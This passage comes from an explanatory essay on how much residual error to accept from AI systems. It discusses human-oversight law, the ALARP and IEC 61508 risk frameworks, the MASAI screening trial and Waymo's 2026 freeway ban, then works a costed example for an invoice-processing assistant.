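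Data protection law already covers some of these cases. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can contest decisions with serious effects that software made alone, and ask for a human to intervene. An employer may try to get around these rights by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

### A reviewer without effective review

Critics argue that laws on human oversight may ensure only that a reviewer is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says an authority can easily see that a company has assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person can find an error. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. The clinicians were qualified and free to disagree with the AI, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its assistance.

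Gan and Gan add that the AI Act requires competent reviewers but doesn't specify how companies should keep them competent once AI does the routine work. Punzi and colleagues point out that a company building a hiring tool on another firm's model may not know enough about the model to explain its limits to the employer. Dobbe cites the concern that oversight rules may legitimise harmful systems and shift the blame to front-line staff who have little control over them.

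Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do, so a person's presence alone does not satisfy the law. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system remains high-risk if the person reviewing it can't in fact overturn its output. Courts can also examine what reviewers do in practice. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff had more than symbolic involvement in closing drivers' accounts over alleged fraud.

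The difficulty is therefore mainly about evidence, so authorities could ask for test results as well as training records. Birch could show an inspector a named overseer, a training certificate for every clerk and a working "reject" button. But if the inspector asked for a test with 50 planted errors and one minute to check each draft, the clerks would find about nine of the errors.

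## How much residual error is acceptable

Even Alder, the better run of those two firms, makes 99 wrong payments a month after all its checks. Whether it can accept this depends on how many errors remain, how much harm they do, and who may decide that the harm is tolerable. Alder can count the errors with an audit and find much of the harm in its accounts, but it can't determine who is entitled to decide by measuring anything.

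Whether residual error is acceptable depends on the size of the losses as well as the error rate. Suppose the invoice company loses €20 on each of 40 wrong payments one month, and €2 million on a single wrong payment the next. The error rate falls from 0.4% to 0.01%, while the loss rises from €800 to €2 million. The company could reasonably accept the €800 loss if preventing it would cost more in clerks' time. To prevent another €2 million loss, it needs a new control, such as a second signature on large payments, though this wouldn't prevent the small errors.

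How much error is acceptable also depends on who bears the loss. A company may take risks with its own money, but it has less right to accept errors on behalf of a small supplier that needs the payment to cover wages, and even less on behalf of job applicants, who get none of the savings.

Britain debated this in the 1980s over nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, as HSE recounts in the resulting document.

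People sometimes demand strict safety measures even when harm is rare. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the example of four young people who died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Deaths during adventure activities had been rare, but the government then began to license providers because people expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after the young.

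### Four standards

One standard is that an AI system should be **no worse than the people who did the work before**. The best argument for this standard is that rejecting a system that makes fewer errors than the current staff exposes customers or patients to avoidable errors. The main objection is that AI and people can make very different errors even when their error rates are equal.

Under a **lowest expected cost** rule, the company adds the cost of errors to the cost of preventing them and chooses the option with the lowest total, as in Lijo's threshold for checking. This keeps the company from spending time on trivial errors that it could spend on serious ones. But HSE objects that such a rule puts no upper limit on risk. The rule also allows one party's savings to outweigh another's losses. A company that saved €20,000 a month by dropping its checks would satisfy the rule even if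 its suppliers lost €15,000 a month as a result.

One standard is to keep risk **as low as reasonably practicable, below a fixed ceiling**. Nobody has to bear a risk above the ceiling, however much others benefit. Below it, the company keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This protects individuals without demanding perfection, but somebody has to choose the ceiling and decide what "far more" means.

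**No tolerance for certain errors.** A firm rule is harder to weaken gradually than a numerical limit. It might have prevented Birch from cutting its checking time in small steps. However, nobody can guarantee zero errors, and even a long test without errors leaves the upper bound on the error rate above zero. Taken literally, the standard would rule out every system and every clerk. It works better as a rule that requires the company to block every known way the error can happen and to stop the system if it happens anyway.

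These standards can be combined, and the British framework for safety at work combines the middle two.

### The British ceiling and practicability test

HSE's framework divides risks into three regions. The limits in the table are for one person's risk of death in a year, and the last column follows HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

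| Annual risk of death | Region | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | No argument is enough, and it must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if ALARP | Further reductions are not reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | It follows up-to-date codes and good practice |

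The limit for the public is ten times stricter because others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the actual risk was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 in the service sector. The practicability test therefore decides most cases.

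That test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about an unsecured mine roadway. According to HSE, an employer can refuse a safety measure as too burdensome only if the money, time or trouble it requires is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a machine exposes each of 1,000 workers to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, which means one death every ten years on average. A guard that halves the risk prevents 0.05 deaths a year, worth £50,000 a year at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. If the guard costs £80,000 a year, its cost exceeds its benefit, but HSE would still expect the employer to install it, because £80,000 is not grossly more than £50,000. The employer could refuse if the guard cost £5 million a year.

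HSE has no formula for how large the disproportion between those two sums must be, but thinks it should be larger when the risk is greater. Whether a particular employer can afford a measure doesn't count. For everyday hazards, an employer can usually follow established good practice instead of doing the calculation.

The vagueness is the framework's main weakness, but an employer who wants to stop reducing risk must still justify that decision. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles. HSE also applies the test to AI that affects health and safety at work. A wrong invoice payment is usually outside HSE's remit, so the invoice company can use the framework's structure but has to choose its own figures.

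### Limits that scale with severity

HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment such as emergency shut-off valves, turn the same idea into design targets. The best known, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, they are:

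| Level | Permitted probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For example, a tank would overflow once every ten years if nothing stopped it. If an overflow could injure one worker and the operator tolerates that once in 200 years, the shut-off valve may fail at most one time in 20, which is level 1. If an overflow could kill several people and the operator tolerates that only once in 20,000 years, the valve may fail at most one time in 2,000, which is level 3.

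The invoice company can do the same division. Suppose the assistant drafts a payment to a stranger's account once a month, and the company would tolerate losing such a payment once in 20 years, or 240 months. Its checks may miss only one such draft in 240. A clerk who catches 60% of errors catches far too few, so the company needs a rule in the payment software. If the assistant also gets 120 dates wrong a month and the company can tolerate 60, the clerk is good enough for dates.

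The targets are harder to verify for a language model than for a valve. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of many similar valves, but a model's errors depend on its input, and several checks may miss the same mistakes.

### Comparing the system with people

To conclude that replacing clerks with the assistant makes nobody worse off, a company needs to know how often the clerks erred and that the assistant errs no more often. The assistant's errors must also be no more serious than the clerks', fall on the same people, not be repeated on a larger scale, and be no harder to correct.

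Few organisations have measured how often their own staff err. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which people misread 3% to 6% of general X-rays. For knee osteoarthritis, human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, and an AI system did so in 13%. Experts also disagree among themselves about this diagnosis, so some of these "errors" may be differences of opinion. The invoice company has a better figure from its silent trial, which found known errors in 0.7% of the clerks' entries. It should compare this with the error rate after the assistant's drafts have been checked (about 1% in the earlier example), not the rate before checking.

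Even if the error rates were equal, the clerks might mostly mistype dates while the assistant mostly misreads amounts. The errors might also shift from one group to another. If total errors fell from 70 to 60 a month but those affecting German suppliers rose from 4 to 40, those suppliers could fairly object.

Repeated mistakes are a more general problem. A clerk who misunderstands a new tax rate gets only their own invoices wrong, but an AI assistant with the same misunderstanding can get every invoice with that rate wrong. Naito adds that where errors do severe harm, people judge a system by its number of serious failures, which can rise while the error rate falls. If an AI tool halves the error rate for letters but the department sends three times as many, the number of wrong letters rises by half. This objection is weaker when AI takes over a fixed amount of work, as at the invoice company.

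People are easier to correct in some ways, and AI systems in others. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that most approved medical AI systems are locked, so they give the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one, while a person can learn from a mistake. But a single software correction can reach every copy of a system, whereas no training course can reach every member of staff who might make the same mistake.

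The comparison with humans is still useful if a premise fails. The company can compare human and assistant errors by type and by supplier group, and require the assistant to outperform humans by a margin where errors could spread quickly.

### A trial against existing practice

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, is a good model for such a comparison because researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and measured both over the same period. In the AI group, the software helped radiologists find cancers and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram.

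The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due (or within two years of a woman's last screening). The final results, published in January 2026 by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
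|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the AI-supported process was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance, here 20%. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the process passed. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

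The margin is a decision about acceptable error. Twenty per cent more than 1.76 per 1,000 women is about 2.11, so the researchers were prepared to accept up to 3.5 additional interval cancers per 10,000 women. The trial can't show that this was the right number. An extra 3.5 women with missed cancers might be acceptable in return for relieving a shortage of radiologists, but those women would not be the ones who benefited.

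The higher sensitivity should be interpreted with some caution, because finding more slow-growing tumours raises it even if dangerous cancers are missed just as often. However, sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). The gain was consistent across ages and breast densities, which partly addresses the concern that errors might shift from one group of women to another.

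The researchers checked for harm before the study ended. Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the AI-supported process found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual process found 5.1. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was enough to show that detection had not declined.

### Whether people forgive machines less

Lenskjold and colleagues became interested in acceptable error when their Copenhagen hospital started using the knee system and it misclassified the first patient. In February 2022, they asked people at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from human readers assessing knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The 44 people who answered gave averages of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

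The survey was small and informal, and its respondents included secretaries and administrative staff as well as radiologists. Everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted 30% error from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. The answers are still striking, because the accepted error rate for AI was about half the rate that either the system or human readers had achieved in studies.

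Other groups have expressed similar views. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64% of respondents wanted AI used for screening to perform better than the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis. The second figure may be higher because specialists gain little from advice that is less accurate than their own judgement. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish interviewees accepted missed cancers from radiologists far more readily than from AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Two of them added that an AI system's errors are systematic and could therefore be catastrophic.

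However, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* had eye patients rank combinations of features and found that the error rate and the presence of a second check mattered most. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little, and whether the checker was human made almost no difference. People may therefore ask for stricter limits on AI when a survey asks directly, but care less about whether a human or an AI decides when they have to weigh that against accuracy. The studies asked different people about different diseases, so this is only one possible explanation.

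A stricter limit for AI than for people can lead to more errors. If a hospital's error rates matched the Danish averages, a stricter limit would make it reject an AI system that was wrong 8% of the time and keep readers who were wrong 11% of the time, resulting in 30 more errors per 1,000 patients. The stricter limit is justified as a margin for errors that could repeat across many cases, or for a system nobody has observed for long. The margin should shrink as evidence accumulates. If two processes make errors that are equally frequent, serious, widespread and easy to correct, there is little reason to prefer one just because the other is a machine.

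### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis are hard to judge by these standards because they have a strong average record but some alarming failures. Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes instead of roughly 1,025. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

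The company has an interest in these figures, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

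On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on 5 November. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led Waymo to pause its freeway service in May, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall. Waymo gradually resumed the service from late July, and its cars again entered construction zones.

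Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Days after the ban, it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), whereas one human driver's bad habit could not require correcting that many cars.

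There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, so its good average is weak evidence about freeways, and weaker still about freeways with closed lanes, where road crews may be standing. California left the cars on city streets, where Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week, so in effect it limited them to conditions with better evidence.

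The strongest argument against the ban is that passengers may switch to human drivers who crash more often. If Waymo's safety advantage on city streets also holds on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the company had carried paying passengers on California's freeways for only a year, and its first correction had not worked. Given that uncertainty, a ban seems reasonable until Waymo can show that its cars handle such hazards safely.

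Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, so miles driven on older versions may not show how safe today's cars are. He also thinks robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. This may be right as a prediction about public trust, but it is harder to accept as a moral requirement, because a car only twice as safe as a human driver still halves the risk of any trip that would have happened anyway.

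### The EU's undefined "acceptable"

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to reduce risks until both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable".

The Act gives no number and doesn't specify whether to compare the system with people, other software or a fixed limit. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets them choose suitable ones. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no single figure would suit both recruitment software and a medical device. The larger gap is that, in practice, the provider makes the first judgment about acceptable error, and it profits from selling the system. Article 9 doesn't require it to ask job applicants how many wrongful rejections they would tolerate.

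### A decision for the invoice assistant

The invoice company is free to set its own limits. Before looking at any results, its finance director writes down four:

- No payment may go to an account that nobody has confirmed.
- At most ten payments a month may have a medium error, one that costs about €400 to put right.
- No group of suppliers may have more than 2% of its payments wrong.
- The total loss from errors may not exceed the loss from the clerks' errors before.

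Small errors cost about €20 each, and a payment to a stranger's account costs €80,000. The table shows the expected results per 10,000 invoices. It starts with the clerks' 70 known errors from the silent trial and the 104 errors that remain when clerks check the 2,000 drafts with the lowest confidence. The split between kinds of error and the effects of the added measures are invented.

| Process | Small errors | Medium errors | Wrong accounts | Total errors | Loss |
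|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 50 | 20 | none seen | 70 | €9,000 |
| Assistant with selective review | 80 | 23 | 1 | 104 | €90,800 |
| Also confirming every new account | 80 | 23 | close to 0 | 103 | €10,800 |
| Also matching amounts with purchase orders | 80 | 8 | close to 0 | 88 | €4,800 |
| Also entering German invoices by hand | 57 | 5 | close to 0 | 62 | €3,140 |

Calling to confirm new bank details costs about €600 a month (17 hours at €36 an hour) and prevents nearly nine tenths of the loss. Matching amounts with purchase orders flags about 300 drafts as doubtful, and clerks spend two minutes checking each one. This costs €360 and prevents €6,000 in losses.

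At that point the assistant makes more errors than the clerks did, 88 compared with 70, but causes about half as much loss. A company that looked only at the error rate would reject it. Even so, the assistant isn't ready for all invoices, because 30 of the 88 errors affect the 500 German ones, a rate of 6%. Clerks enter those invoices by hand until someone has fixed the fault and tested the fix. This takes at most 42 hours a month and brings the German error rate down to about the clerks' usual 0.7%.

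The director also considers checking the 5,000 drafts with the lowest confidence instead of 2,000. The additional 250 hours would cost €9,000 and prevent at most 18 errors. The remaining errors cost about €50 each on average, so this would save at most about €900. Since the extra checks would cost ten times what they save, stopping at 2,000 is defensible when the errors are small and the company can correct them. It might not be if each of the 18 errors meant that an applicant lost a job.

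The process now meets all four limits on paper and takes about 236 hours a month, instead of the 833 clerks would need to enter every invoice at five minutes each. The director approves it for three months. Five medium errors in one month could come from a true average of nearly 12 a month, which is over the limit. If the company finds 15 in three months by comparing its payments with suppliers' statements, the upper bound on that average falls to about eight a month.

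A payment to an unconfirmed account would immediately suspend the approval, and a new model version would require a new decision. The company also adopts Alder's complaints procedure and pays interest on late payments, so that it bears most of the cost of the errors it chose to accept.
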